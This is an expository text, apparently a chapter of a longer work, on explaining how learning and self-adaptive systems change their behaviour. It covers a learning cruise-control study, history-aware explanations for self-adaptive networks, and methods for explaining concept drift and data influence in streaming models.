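After the drives, the researchers asked participants to comment in their own words. Many participants had worked out how system B functioned, and they generally described its driving as more natural and human-like. Their most common criticism was that it didn't communicate with them, and many wanted more information about its decisions.

Six people gave system A the higher overall rating. Some of them preferred the speeds of system B but named its lack of communication as their main reason for rating it lower. Schwager and colleagues don't report how many gave this reason, but the number must be small, and the evidence comes from comments, not from a comparison of the system with and without explanations. Still, these drivers had got the behaviour they wanted and liked the system less because they couldn't tell why it behaved that way.

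Before the study, the researchers told all participants that the functions adapted to drivers' preferences in some way, because drivers in preliminary tests could become confused without this information. This general notice was evidently not enough for participants who wanted to know why the system was driving at a particular speed.

The instrument display made the problem worse. It could show a legal limit of 70 and a set speed of 70 while the car drove faster or slower because of earlier interventions. Both numbers were correct, but neither explained the car's speed. Participants suggested showing an icon or a short text in the instrument cluster in these cases. An icon would indicate that the speed was learned and not a fault, and a text could add the cause, for example "faster here because you accelerated on earlier drives".

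Schwager and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer should also tell customers explicitly that the system learns from interventions, since drivers may feel unsafe in a car whose behaviour they don't understand. The most common preference on straight roads in the road study was for a set speed slightly above the limit, and drivers also need to know, for legal reasons, if their car has learned to speed.

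### Undoing what the car learned by accident

System B learned from every intervention in the simulator, including unintentional ones. The drivers affected found it difficult and irritating to overwrite what it had wrongly learned.

The averaging step helps explain why. It protects the profile from a driver's exaggerated reactions, but it also weakens the driver's corrections. Suppose a driver's foot slips and the car reaches 90 km/h where the target is 70. The new target is the average, 80. If the driver holds the car at 70 on the next three drives, the target falls to 75, then 72.5, then 71.25, getting closer to 70 but never quite reaching it. The driver could restore the old target in one drive by slowing to 60, but only someone who knew the formula would think of that.

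Like the family whose thermostat had learned a visitor's preference, these drivers could not mark an input as an exception. Explaining which drive caused the change would help them only if they could also delete what the assistant learned from it.

### Learning only from consistent interventions

Schwager and colleagues propose two filters that they left out of the simulator study. Software would first classify each intervention by its reason and discard those that don't reflect a preference. The car would then collect the remaining interventions over several drives and change its speed only at places where the driver intervened consistently.

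Schwager trained the classifier on the interventions that the 17 commuters had explained. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 92.1% for separating relevant interventions from irrelevant ones and 77.7% for identifying the exact reason from a list of 29. A rule that treats every press of the accelerator as a preference and every press of the brake as something else would score 75.1% on the first task.

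The classifier recognised over 90% of the preferences that drivers expressed with the accelerator, but only 50 to 75% in each category of preference expressed with the brake. It had no data on crossing traffic, so it often couldn't distinguish braking before a turn out of preference from braking to give way. The braking categories were small, one with only eight examples, so these percentages are rough. If they are about right, a car that filtered interventions with this classifier would learn wishes for higher speeds more reliably than wishes for lower ones.

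The classifier also can't be expected to catch a slip of the foot, because Schwager removed unintentional interventions from the data before training it. The second filter probably would, since a driver is unlikely to slip at the same spot on several drives. Like the Nest's rule of two similar adjustments, this filter would let through a temporary habit, such as slowing down for two weeks of roadworks. It would also make the assistant slower to learn real preferences.

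This filter would make the change much easier to explain. Without it, the driver can't tell whether the car learned a speed from one odd drive or ten ordinary ones. The filter ensures that every learned speed is based on a pattern, which the display could report in a message such as "You accelerated here on four of your last five drives." The driver can check that against memory. "You prefer to drive faster here" would be riskier, because the classifier may have misidentified the reason.

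### What to show, and when

Schwager and colleagues didn't test the icon or the text. Experiments with other automated cars offer some guidance, although those cars did not learn from their drivers.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator in which the car overlooked six hazards without warning. A display projected onto the view ahead showed some drivers boxes around the objects the car had detected. Others saw the car's planned path, both or neither. The boxes alone improved drivers' awareness of the situation compared with no display. The planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and both together by about 21, on a scale where answers averaged 46. The type of display had no significant effect of its own on whether drivers took over successfully, but a further analysis suggested it may help indirectly by improving awareness.

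Drivers who saw the planned path thus put more trust in a car that was repeatedly failing. Displaying the learned speed for the next bend might similarly make that speed seem trustworthy, whether it came from months of consistent driving or a single mistake. Drivers also need to know where the speed came from to judge whether to trust it.

Other research supports giving the reason. *When2Talk* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explaining why a car acts can improve understanding and trust more than describing what it does. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), reports an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which answers to "why not" questions improved understanding most. In a car with a learned speed, the driver's "why not" question would be why the car isn't doing the 70 shown on the display.

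The explanation also has to be short enough to read while driving. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites one study in which showing the predicted paths of other road users increased drivers' mental load, and another in which extra explanations in a phone app did not help. These findings favour a few words in the instrument cluster over a full history in an app. A driver who wants to delete a wrongly learned speed would still need the history, but could look at it when parked.

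Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more on the need for an explanation after a near-crash than in ordinary driving. A learned speed is part of ordinary driving, but it can surprise the driver on the first trip after a change. The text would be most useful on that trip, shortly before the car departs from the displayed speed. On later commutes, the icon would probably be enough.

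## Self-adaptive networks that explain themselves from their own history

A driver whose car has learned a new speed can remember pressing the pedal, but the operator of a sensor network usually has no memory of what prompted a change. The software adjusts its settings in response to conditions such as radio interference or a weak battery, which nobody in the control room experienced. Engineers call software that reconfigures a running system in this way *self-adaptive*. Since at least 2012, some have worked on versions that can explain their own changes, mostly by recording what the software measured and concluded.

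### The loop behind the changes

Most self-adaptive software runs in a loop. It monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether the system still meets its goals, plans a change if necessary, and executes it. These steps share a store of knowledge, which holds the goals and the latest measurements.

*Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated network that copies data between servers to protect it from loss. The network should be reliable and use little energy, and it can link its servers in two ways. A minimum spanning tree saves energy by using only the links needed to reach every server, while a redundant tree adds spare links to make the network more reliable. In each round, or timeslice, the software measures energy use and the number of connections. These measurements are imprecise, so it uses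 them to estimate the probability, or *belief*, that the network is meeting each goal. It then looks several rounds ahead and sets the links to whichever arrangement has the higher expected reward.

Like most self-adaptive systems, this network responds to measurements of its environment and doesn't learn from implicit feedback. The methods for explaining such systems are still useful for systems that learn from people, because the operator's difficulty is similar. Many small inputs move an estimate, and the visible change comes only when the estimate has moved far enough to alter a decision. A record designed for connection counts could also hold the hospital porters' trolley trips, but it would have to include the software's interpretation of each trip. Unlike a connection count, which is a fact about the network, a trip by the lift counts in favour of the lift only because the software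 interprets it that way.

### Explaining a change by the goal it served

Developers usually write down a system's requirements before they build it, and the finished program contains no record of them. In *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues (2012) propose that the running software keep a model of its requirements. The model links each option to the goals it helps or harms. Where goals conflict, it also includes the assumption that settled the choice, which they call a *claim*.

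The introductory example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. Cleaning at night is cheaper, but someone who gets up in the dark might trip over the robot. The developers settle the conflict by assuming there is no tripping hazard. The robot can't measure a hazard directly, so they break this claim down into things it can check, such as whether the light level stays constant and whether anything bumps into it. If someone switches on a light, the claim fails, and the robot changes to cleaning when the flat is empty.

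The owners later find that the robot costs more to run than they expected. The explanation would be that it has to avoid tripping people and couldn't clean at night because the occupants often woke up and turned on the lights. This is close to implicit feedback, since a person who turns on a light to fetch a glass of water isn't instructing the robot. However, the software infers a hazard rather than a preference. The explanation also combines two levels of abstraction, the goal and the signals, which gives the owners something specific to object to. In the example, they ask for a rule like the Nest's, so that the schedule would change only after two interrupted nights in a row.

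Bencomo and colleagues applied the method to GridStix, a network of 14 battery- and solar-powered sensors that predicted floods on the River Ribble in north-west England. The sensors could send data by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. In the laboratory, Wi-Fi kept the network connected more reliably but used more power, so the developers specified it for high water and floods. They recorded the claim behind this choice, that Bluetooth would be too risky.

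The software kept comparing how often the network broke into pieces under each technology. Once it had enough data to conclude that Bluetooth was no worse, the claim failed, so the software re-evaluated its options and changed to Bluetooth. A log would show the reading that completed the required data immediately before the change. But the explanation "Bluetooth has turned out to be no riskier than Wi-Fi" covers all the readings, so an operator who hears it won't mistake the last one for the cause.

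Like GridStix, the hospital robot could record a claim, in this case that porters who take the lift prefer it. GridStix could test its own claim by counting lost connections. The robot's software couldn't test this one without help because it has no sensor for preference.

The river deployment had ended before these experiments, so the researchers used a simulator based on several months of its data. At 30% cloud cover, the network lasted about 250 hours with claims, compared with 180 without them. Above roughly 40% cloud cover, the claims made no difference. The researchers didn't test the explanations on operators, so these figures measure only how well the network adapted.

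The explanations in the 2012 work are the researchers' own interpretation of the model and the history. *Self-explanation in adaptive systems based on runtime goal-based models* (Welsh, Bencomo and colleagues, 2014) went further and derived explanations in a domain-specific language, a small formal language designed for one purpose. The approach suits systems that choose from a limited list of options defined in advance, unlike a car that can learn any speed at any point on the road.

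### A record of every belief

Unlike a claim, which either holds or fails, a belief can drift for a long time before anything visible happens, as the hospital robot's score did from Monday to Thursday. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues observe that some self-adaptive systems compress their history so much that users can't recover what a decision was based on. The robot's score is an extreme case, since users can't recover any of the five trips that produced it from the number 0.528.

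The proposed remedy, *history-aware explanation*, records every stage of the process. At the end of each timeslice, the network's software logs its measurements, its belief about each goal, the thresholds for counting a goal as met, the expected value of each arrangement and the arrangement it chose. An indexing program called Hawk turns the log into a graph that connects each decision to the observations and beliefs behind it. Hawk compares this graph with the previous version and stores the differences as a new point in time. Earlier versions remain available, so a user can query the software's state at any past moment, even while the network is running.

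The query language has terms for time, such as "always", "never", "when" and "until". With a graph like this for the hospital robot, an operator could find the last moment when the score was still 0.2 and then list every signal that came afterwards, which would be all five trolley trips, starting with Monday's. A fair comparison between the old and new routes has to start from the point where the belief began to change, and this query finds it.

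Parra-Ullauri and colleagues wrote a query for a different worry. Software that plans ahead sometimes makes a choice that looks bad at first, and an operator who sees the network getting worse may lose confidence in it. The query searches the past for choices that looked bad and turned out well. If S(t) is the belief that the network is meeting its reliability goal in timeslice t, and the threshold is 0.9, a match has to satisfy at least these conditions:

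S(t) < 0.9, S(t + 1) < S(t) and S(t + 2) > S(t)

In a simulation of 2,000 timeslices, the query found 29 matches. One of them began at timeslice 719:

| Timeslice | Arrangement | Belief that the reliability goal is met |
|---|---|---|
| 719 | Minimum spanning tree | 0.852 |
| 720 | Minimum spanning tree | 0.841 |
| 721 | Minimum spanning tree | 0.935 |
| 722 | Minimum spanning tree | 0.943 |

The belief started below the threshold, fell slightly, and then rose above it, while the arrangement stayed the same. According to Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, examples like this let the software explain why it made a decision and prepare users for choices whose benefits come later.

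The table doesn't quite support that. The software had chosen the minimum spanning tree, the less reliable of the two arrangements, so the rise in reliability may be due more to network conditions than to the decision. The query doesn't compare the outcome with what a redundant tree would have achieved. A belief that fluctuates at random around 0.93 would also sometimes dip below 0.9 and recover, and some of those dips would match the query even if the software had no foresight.

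The query also collects only successes. An operator who sees 29 decisions that turned out well, but none that looked bad and stayed bad, cannot judge how patient to be with the next dip. To help operators calibrate their trust, the display would need to include both counts.

### What the record costs

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues measured the overhead of the record on a laptop, running the query after every timeslice. In one version, the query searched the entire history each time. In the other, the user specified the situations of interest in advance, Hawk marked them as they occurred, and the query went straight to the marks.

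| | Time for 2,000 timeslices | Added time | Size of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 37.49 min | – | – |
| Search of the entire history | 43.54 min | 16% | 5 MB |
| Search of marked moments | 38.36 min | 2% | 14 MB |

Marking reduced the median query time from 162 to 12 milliseconds. But it only helps with questions that somebody anticipated, and operators tend to ask about changes they didn't expect. For those, they can still run a full search, which never took longer than half a second in the test. An earlier prototype was far less practical because it lengthened a run of 1,000 timeslices from about 18 minutes to 95.

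The simulated run lasted well under an hour, however, and both the database and the search time grow with the history. If they grew in proportion to it, and a real network made decisions at the same pace for a year, the smaller database would reach about 70 gigabytes and a full search would take over an hour. A home thermostat would not have this problem, because people in Nest Labs' trial adjusted theirs only about 30 times in six weeks, and a record of that would fit on any device.

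For long-running networks, the researchers consider keeping only recent timeslices, a sample of them, or those that match a situation of interest. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues (2021), in *Event-driven Temporal Models for Explanations*, built a version that can store only events matching set patterns. They used it on software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. They report that developers could use it to follow how a metric had changed and how that metric related to others.

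All of these savings can distort the explanation of a gradual change. If the hospital's record covered only the last two days, the trips from early in the week would be gone by Thursday evening. Thursday's porter would then look even more like the cause, and the operator wouldn't know anything was missing.

### When an explanation is worth the delay

An operator may not have time to read an explanation during an emergency. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, treat explaining as one more action that the software can plan. They weigh how much an explanation improves the operator's ability to take part in an adaptation against drawbacks such as delay. They calculate this with a probabilistic model checker, a program that works out how likely each outcome is if the software follows a given plan.

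Their example is a news website with a sudden surge of traffic. The surge may come from readers, or it may be a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a site with requests until real visitors can't reach it. A much simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the decision depends on:

net benefit = (p₁ − p₀) × V − C

Here p₀ is the probability that the operator takes the right action without an explanation, p₁ the probability with one, V the value of the right action and C the value lost to the delay. Suppose an explanation raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.85, the right action is worth 100 points and the delay loses 10. The net benefit is 15 points, so the software should explain. If the site is close to collapse and the same delay loses 30 points, the net benefit is −5 and the explanation should wait. The net benefit is also −5 for an experienced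 operator whose probability is already 0.80 without an explanation, even if the delay loses only 10 points.

The formula needs p₀ and p₁, which can only come from observing operators at work. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a scenario, so it is still unclear how well these numbers could be estimated in practice. A calculation that considers only the current incident would also undervalue explanations of lasting changes. The dispatcher who learns on Thursday that the hospital robot now uses the lift may gain nothing that afternoon, but will know where to look the next time the robot is late.

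*Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to notices that prepare a person for a coming task, using the example of people and robots delivering goods together. A designer could use the same approach to decide whether to warn the dispatcher on Wednesday, when the robot was one trolley away from switching. The warning would take a moment of the dispatcher's attention and might be unnecessary, since the next porter might not have come until the following week.

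*Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers operators who supervise an automated plant and intervene when an adaptation looks questionable. A CPS-VO project report, *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (2022), describes an evaluation of the framework on a realistic industrial control system. In such a plant, an explanation may give the operator a reason to step in, which is the opposite of the effect the London heating researchers wanted.

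### Asking the operator to rank new conditions

Operators sometimes know which of two imperfect outcomes people would prefer, which no measurement can tell them. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024) estimates how much this knowledge helps, using a simulation of a network of 16 battery-powered sensors on a university campus in Leuven. In every cycle, the software chooses among 1,296 ways of routing the sensors' messages, each with an estimated energy use and an estimated packet loss (the share of messages that never arrive).

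The 1,296 options are too many to rank by hand, so people rank regions on a chart of packet loss against energy use. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, assigns each option to a region, and the software picks an option from the best region it can find. This works until conditions change. For example, building work near the sensors can cause so much interference that most options fall in parts of the chart that nobody has ranked. In the researchers' main scenario, packet loss rose to 38% after such a change, although better choices would have kept it below 18%.

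Their solution, *lifelong self-adaptation*, adds a second loop that supervises the first one's learning. Every ten cycles, it checks whether more than a fifth of the options lie outside the known regions. If so, it proposes new regions and displays them to the operator. The operator can correct the grouping by drawing a box around options that belong together, and then ranks all the regions, old and new, by preference. The display shows that conditions have changed but not why, so an operator couldn't tell from it whether the interference will end when the building work does.

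Gheibi and Weyns tested 24 scenarios, combining six orders in which new regions could appear with two sets of preferences, each with and without operator feedback. Utility, a score in which packet loss counts for 80% and energy use for 20%, averaged 0.79 with feedback and 0.68 without. In the main scenario, feedback brought packet loss back down to 18%. For three of the six orders, feedback made no significant difference to utility, apparently because the old classifier still worked well enough.

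No human operator took part in these runs. The simulator supplied the rankings from the fixed preferences, so 0.79 is the result for an operator who always answers and never makes a mistake. Without feedback, the new regions stayed unranked and the software in effect kept its old classifier. The gap of 0.11 therefore measures the benefit of knowing people's preferences about new conditions. It doesn't show that real operators could express those preferences accurately through this display.

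The ranking is explicit feedback, so the network doesn't have to guess, as the Nest does, whether people who do nothing are satisfied.

Even when asked directly, people may not know what they prefer until they see what they would give up with each choice. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2022) group similar plans and use decision trees, which are charts of successive yes-or-no questions, to show how the weight given to each goal leads to a different plan. Such an explanation would suit an operator whose network had changed because a colleague altered the weights. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37* describes a related study in which people negotiated over such goals and found the software's help with detecting and resolving conflicts very useful. The study was about setting goals, not understanding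 a later change in behaviour.

### From what came before to what caused it

A complete history shows everything that preceded a change, including much that had nothing to do with it. The records from timeslice 720 show that the belief in the network's reliability fell after the software chose the minimum spanning tree, but not whether it would also have fallen with a redundant tree.

To answer that, the operator needs a model of how the system works and a record of what it did. Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, call this an explanation model. It connects events with the system's reactions so that software can trace a reaction to its causes, and it may also allow simulations of what would happen in other circumstances. Klös and colleagues developed a loop that monitors the system, analyses whether anyone needs an explanation, builds one from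 the model and presents it in a form that suits the recipient. The need for an explanation can depend on how rare the situation is and how much experience the person has with it.

Building an explanation model from scratch is a lot of work, so Schwammberger and Klös propose extracting it from the formal design that engineers have already used to verify the system. In their example, a self-driving car may enter a crossing only if it has the highest priority and its path is free. The design lists these conditions next to the action they permit, so the explanation can cite them as reasons. Experts would then hide the details the audience doesn't need and translate the rest. An engineer can be told that the car braked because a variable was about to exceed a limit, but a passenger needs to hear which traffic rule that limit represents. The paper describes the process but does not implement it.

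Learning complicates this plan, because a model extracted before the system goes into service describes how the system behaved then. Schwammberger and Klös allow for updates to the model while the system is running. Without them, the explanations would become less accurate with every change and would be least reliable for the behaviour operators ask about most.

A designer who has both a model and a record could replay the past with one thing changed. For the hospital robot, this means applying the scoring rule to the stored trips with one or more left out. For the data-copying network, it would mean restarting the simulation at timeslice 719 with a redundant tree, many times to average out chance. The replay is only as accurate as the model of the surroundings. A model of network traffic may be accurate enough, but replaying the learning car's history would also require predicting how the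 driver would have reacted to speeds that the car never drove.

Software that plans ahead is harder to explain from its history, because it acts on results it expects, which a record of past events doesn't include. Ruggeri (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explains an action by its expected outcomes at each future step, such as the probability of a certain event. At timeslice 719, the operator might have read that the software estimated a 90% chance that the network would meet its reliability goal within three rounds. That would be a more direct reason for the decision than 29 similar past cases, and the operator could check the forecast three rounds later.

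Some researchers propose using a large language model to summarise such forecasts for people without technical training. The same could be done for the results of a history query, which are otherwise long lists of timeslices and decimals. The risk is that a summary can imply an intention or a cause that the data don't establish. "Reliability fell and then recovered" accurately summarises the table above, but "The network accepted a brief fall in order to become more reliable" adds both, and an operator who sees only that sentence can't tell that they are unsupported. A safer design would attach the records to each sentence and permit words such as "because" only where a model or a replay supports them.

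Other current work adapts the explanation to the person. RTG CAUSE's *Self-Explaining Adaptive Software*, a research project, aims to reduce operators' mental load by focusing on what they don't yet know. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes a dialogue system that revises its strategy as its estimate of the listener's knowledge changes. In a control room, two operators might therefore get different explanations of the same change, and the same operator might get a shorter one next month. The software may overestimate what someone knows, for example by treating a lack of questions as a sign of understanding. The explanations themselves would then depend on implicit feedback, and the record would have to include what each operator had seen and why the software left the rest out.

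## Models that learn from a data stream: measuring what changed and which data changed it

The self-adaptive networks' records are readable because they track a few beliefs that engineers have named in advance. A model that learns directly from data may contain thousands of learned numbers, none of them named. A hypothetical company buys electricity for its cold stores. Every half-hour, its forecasting model predicts the next price from inputs such as demand, wind speed and time of day. When the real price arrives, the software compares it with the forecast and adjusts the model slightly, which adds up to more than 17,000 updates a year. One spring, the operator notices that forecasts for calm evenings are higher than they used to be, and wants to know why.

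This forecaster learns from actual prices, which are the correct answers to its forecasts, not implicit feedback about what somebody wants. The same methods could be applied to implicit feedback such as a stream of clicks or thermostat adjustments. The evidence for these methods comes from recorded data and simulations, not from operators.

### Drift, and the difference between noticing it and explaining it

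*Concept drift* is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that a model must follow. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, split it into two parts. If x stands for the inputs, y for the correct output and P for a probability at time t, then

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) × Pₜ(y | x)

The first factor describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. A cold winter changes it by adding hours of high demand, even if a given demand still leads to the same price. The second factor describes which output goes with which inputs. If a power station closes, the same demand and wind may lead to a higher price. A change in the second factor is called *real drift*, and it usually makes the old model wrong.

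Drift can be sudden or gradual, and it can recur, as seasonal patterns do. An operator who sees unfamiliar forecasts in November may be looking at behaviour the model last showed a year ago.

Software can tell the operator when drift occurred by comparing the model's recent errors with its earlier ones. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift*, argue that this is usually not enough to decide whether to adapt the model, repeat an analysis or intervene by hand. They also point out that detecting drift is easier than explaining it, because one changed input is enough to detect drift, but an explanation should ideally name every input that changed.

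Some models don't even provide a date for the change. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020) distinguishes active methods, which look for drift explicitly, from passive ones, which adjust the model continuously. The cold-store forecaster is passive, so its model changed through hundreds of small updates between the time before the power station closed and the time after, and the software flagged none of them as significant.

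### How much the model relies on each input

*Permutation feature importance* measures how much a model relies on an input without reading the model's internal numbers. It shuffles that input's values and measures how much worse the model gets. If a model's forecasts are just as good with the wrong wind speed, the model isn't using wind speed. The original method needs the whole dataset at once. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to models that learn continuously.

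Each time an observation arrives, the software makes two forecasts. The first uses the real inputs, and the second replaces one of them with a value from an earlier observation. The difference between the two errors shows how much the model needed the real value:

λₜ = |forecast with the replaced input − y| − |forecast with the real inputs − y|

A single replacement proves little, because an old value may happen to be close to the new one or even improve the forecast by luck. The software therefore keeps a running average φ, which is the importance score:

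φₜ = (1 − α) × φₜ₋₁ + α × λₜ

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older observations lose weight in the score. Suppose the price on a calm evening is €88 and the forecast is €86, an error of 2. Given the wind speed from an earlier, windy evening instead, the model forecasts €71, an error of 17, so λ is 17 − 2 = 15. If the score for wind was 5 and α is 0.01, the new score is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 15 = 5.10.

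Fumagalli and colleagues found values of α between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments. With a higher α, an operator sees changes sooner, but the score also reacts more to noise. If the score were 5 and λ averaged 15 from now on, the score would take about 69 updates to rise to 10 at α = 0.01, which is a day and a half for a half-hourly forecaster. At α = 0.001 it would take about two weeks.

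Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on a stream of artificial records describing people by features such as age, salary and education. A model had to sort the people into two classes. After 10,000 observations, the researchers changed the sorting rule so that the correct class depended on age and education instead of age and salary. Salary's score fell and education's rose almost at once, and the scores stayed close to those from a conventional calculation repeated at intervals.

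But the chart also gave weight to commission, which neither rule used. The generator that produces the artificial people derives commission from salary, so the model could use commission as a stand-in for salary. The score correctly showed that the model used commission, but it was misleading about the rule. An operator who saw the same chart for a real system might conclude that commission affects the outcome, and would find nothing in the scores to contradict this.

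Correlated inputs cause a second problem. Replacing only the salary creates people whose commission doesn't fit their pay, unlike anyone the model has learned from. Its errors on these impossible cases count towards the score. Using old values as replacements can have the same effect. When Fumagalli and colleagues changed the distribution of an input in a stream of electricity data, replacements drawn evenly from the entire past distorted the scores. Replacements drawn mostly from recent observations did not, and the researchers recommend these for streams whose inputs drift.

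Even an accurate score leaves out most of what the operator asked. If the score for wind rises from 5 to 12, the model relies on wind more than before. The score doesn't show whether calm weather now means higher or lower prices, or why the change happened.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself

The 2022 paper by Muschalik and colleagues starts from what the operator already knows. Someone who understood last month's model doesn't need a complete explanation of today's, only of the difference. The software keeps an earlier version as a reference and measures how far the current one has moved away from it:

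Δ = average of |current forecast − reference forecast|

The average runs over a sample of situations. Four invented ones, each equally common, show how it works:

| Situation | Reference forecast (€) | Current forecast (€) | Difference (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy afternoon | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Windy evening | 55 | 56 | 1 |
| Calm afternoon | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Calm evening | 75 | 88 | 13 |

Here Δ is 4. The measure ignores changes that affect only the model's internal structure. For example, a decision tree can rearrange its branches completely and still give the same forecasts, and an operator has no reason to be told about that.

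Muschalik and colleagues propose to explain a change by listing which inputs have become more or less important since the reference version. Their software does this only when the model's performance has changed significantly and Δ exceeds a threshold. The operator can adjust both conditions. This is a practical answer to the problem of too many notices that Ferrario and Hatherley described, but each condition can miss some changes.

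An average can hide a large change in a rare situation. If calm evenings made up only a twentieth of the sample and nothing else had changed, Δ would be 0.65, and with a threshold of 1 the operator would not be told that the forecast for those evenings had risen by €13. A company that buys most of its power on calm evenings would want to give them more weight.

The performance condition misses changes when the model adapts well. On a stream of electricity-price data, Fumagalli and colleagues observed a model whose importance scores shifted clearly as it adapted to drift, while its accuracy showed no visible change. A system that explains updates only when accuracy changes might never explain such an update. Δ is the more relevant trigger for an operator who wants to know about changed behaviour.

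The same comparison is possible for a single forecast. Some methods divide a forecast into contributions from each input, which add up to the forecast. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) describes changes in these contributions over time as a direct consequence of model updates and concept drift. An operator could compare the contributions for a typical calm evening before and after the change, and see that low wind used to add €10 and now adds €23.

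*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that equally accurate models can produce conflicting importance scores because of the particular sample they learned from or chance during training. Comparisons of scores before and after an update therefore need care, since wind might become "more important" although nothing in the electricity market has changed.

A natural remedy is to train several models and either average their importance scores or average their forecasts before measuring importance. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the true price is €60 and two models forecast €56 and €64. With the wind speed replaced, they forecast €50 and €66. The first model's squared error rises from 16 to 100 and the second's from 16 to 36, so the average importance is 52. If the forecasts are averaged first, the combined forecast moves from €60 to €58, its squared error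 rises from 0 to 4, and the importance is only 4. As its title suggests, the paper favours combining the models before measuring importance.

An easier precaution for the cold-store company would be to train a few forecasters on the same stream with different random settings. A shift in importance that appears in only one of them is probably caused by randomness in training.

### What distinguishes the new data from the old

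Hinder and colleagues examine the data, whereas the methods above examine the model. They split the stream into observations from before and after the drift, train a classifier to predict which period an observation comes from, and then explain the classifier.

If nothing has changed, the classifier cannot tell old data from new, and with equal amounts of each it can only give every example a 50% probability of being recent. Wherever it does better, the data must have changed, and whatever it uses to tell the periods apart describes the drift. Suppose the cold-store company includes the price among the classifier's inputs. A windy afternoon at €40 gets a probability of about 50%, because such afternoons occurred in both periods. A calm evening at €88 might get 97%, and a calm evening at €75 only 8%. The operator can tell from these probabilities that the change concerns calm evenings and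 their prices.

The classifier's inputs have to include the price. With only weather, demand and time of day, it would not detect a change in how prices depend on them.

All of the many methods for explaining classifiers can also be used to explain drift. Hinder and colleagues illustrate the choice between them with pictures from a zoo where grey foxes have replaced red ones. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would mark the fox, but wouldn't show whether the foxes have changed colour or disappeared. A counterfactual explanation would show a picture of a red fox beside the same picture with a grey fox instead, which a visitor would understand immediately. The equivalent for the forecaster is a pair of calm evenings that are alike except that the price is €75 on one and €88 on the other.

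Sometimes a list of inputs is all the operator needs. In a simulated water network, Hinder and colleagues made two pressure sensors fail at different times. All the sensors' readings also vary with water consumption, which depends on the hour, the weather and even large sports events. The importance scores identified the faulty sensors, with some delay. Each input corresponds to a device, so an operator given its name knows where to send a technician. A burst pipe would be harder to diagnose, since it would presumably affect several healthy sensors nearby, and the scores might point to all of them.

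The explanation is reliable only if the classifier can learn the difference between the periods. In another experiment, the researchers altered between one and five inputs and checked whether the scores ranked those inputs above the others. With a simple linear classifier and ordinary permutation importance, the ranking was no better than chance because the classifier could not learn this difference. More flexible classifiers did much better in many of the tests, although the task became harder as more inputs were altered.

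This approach also needs a date that separates old data from new, and any date is arbitrary when the change is gradual. For gradual change, Hinder and colleagues train a model to predict when an observation occurred, not just whether it came before or after a chosen date. A decision tree does this by dividing observations into groups with a similar history. One group of calm evenings might appear throughout the year, another only until February, and a third increasingly often since then.

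*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) combines evidence about the data, the model and its explanations. One of its tests swaps the labels of two groups of data points without moving the points. This changes the average position of each class, but that change alone can't show whether the labels were swapped or the points moved. The old and new models disagree by about 0.5 on average, which indicates a severe change but not its cause. Group counterfactuals, the third kind of evidence, describe how a whole group of cases would have to change to end up in the other class. A change in their direction indicates that the model now uses different decision logic.

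This is more informative than a measure of the drift's size. But the "root cause" in this test is a changed rule, and an operator would still want to know what changed the rule.

### Which past examples shaped a forecast

An operator may also ask which data produced the new behaviour. If the forecaster learned high prices from a week when a meter was faulty, the remedy is to remove that week. *Influence functions* estimate how an output would differ if the model had never seen a particular training example. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the example, but doing this thousands of times is usually too expensive. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation:

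forecast without the example − forecast with it ≈ (1/n) × aᵀ H⁻¹ b

Here n is the number of training examples. The vector b describes how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The matrix H describes how tightly the data as a whole constrain the parameters, and a describes how much the forecast changes when the parameters change. An example therefore has a large influence if it pulls strongly on parameters that the other data constrain only weakly and that the forecast depends on.

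A simple forecaster predicts the average of past prices. If it has seen ten calm evenings, eight at €75 and two at €100, it predicts €80. For this model, the formula reduces to (forecast − price of the removed evening) / n.

| Removed evenings | Influence estimate (€) | Actual change (€) |
|---|---|---|
| One at €100 | −2.00 | −2.22 |
| Both at €100 | −4.00 | −5.00 |

The estimate for removing one evening is nearly right, but adding the estimates for both predicts that the forecast will fall by 4, when it actually falls by 5. Once the first expensive evening is removed, the second is one of nine instead of one of ten, so it has more effect on the forecast. The formula measures each example's influence with all the others in place, and it assumes that removing an example is a small change.

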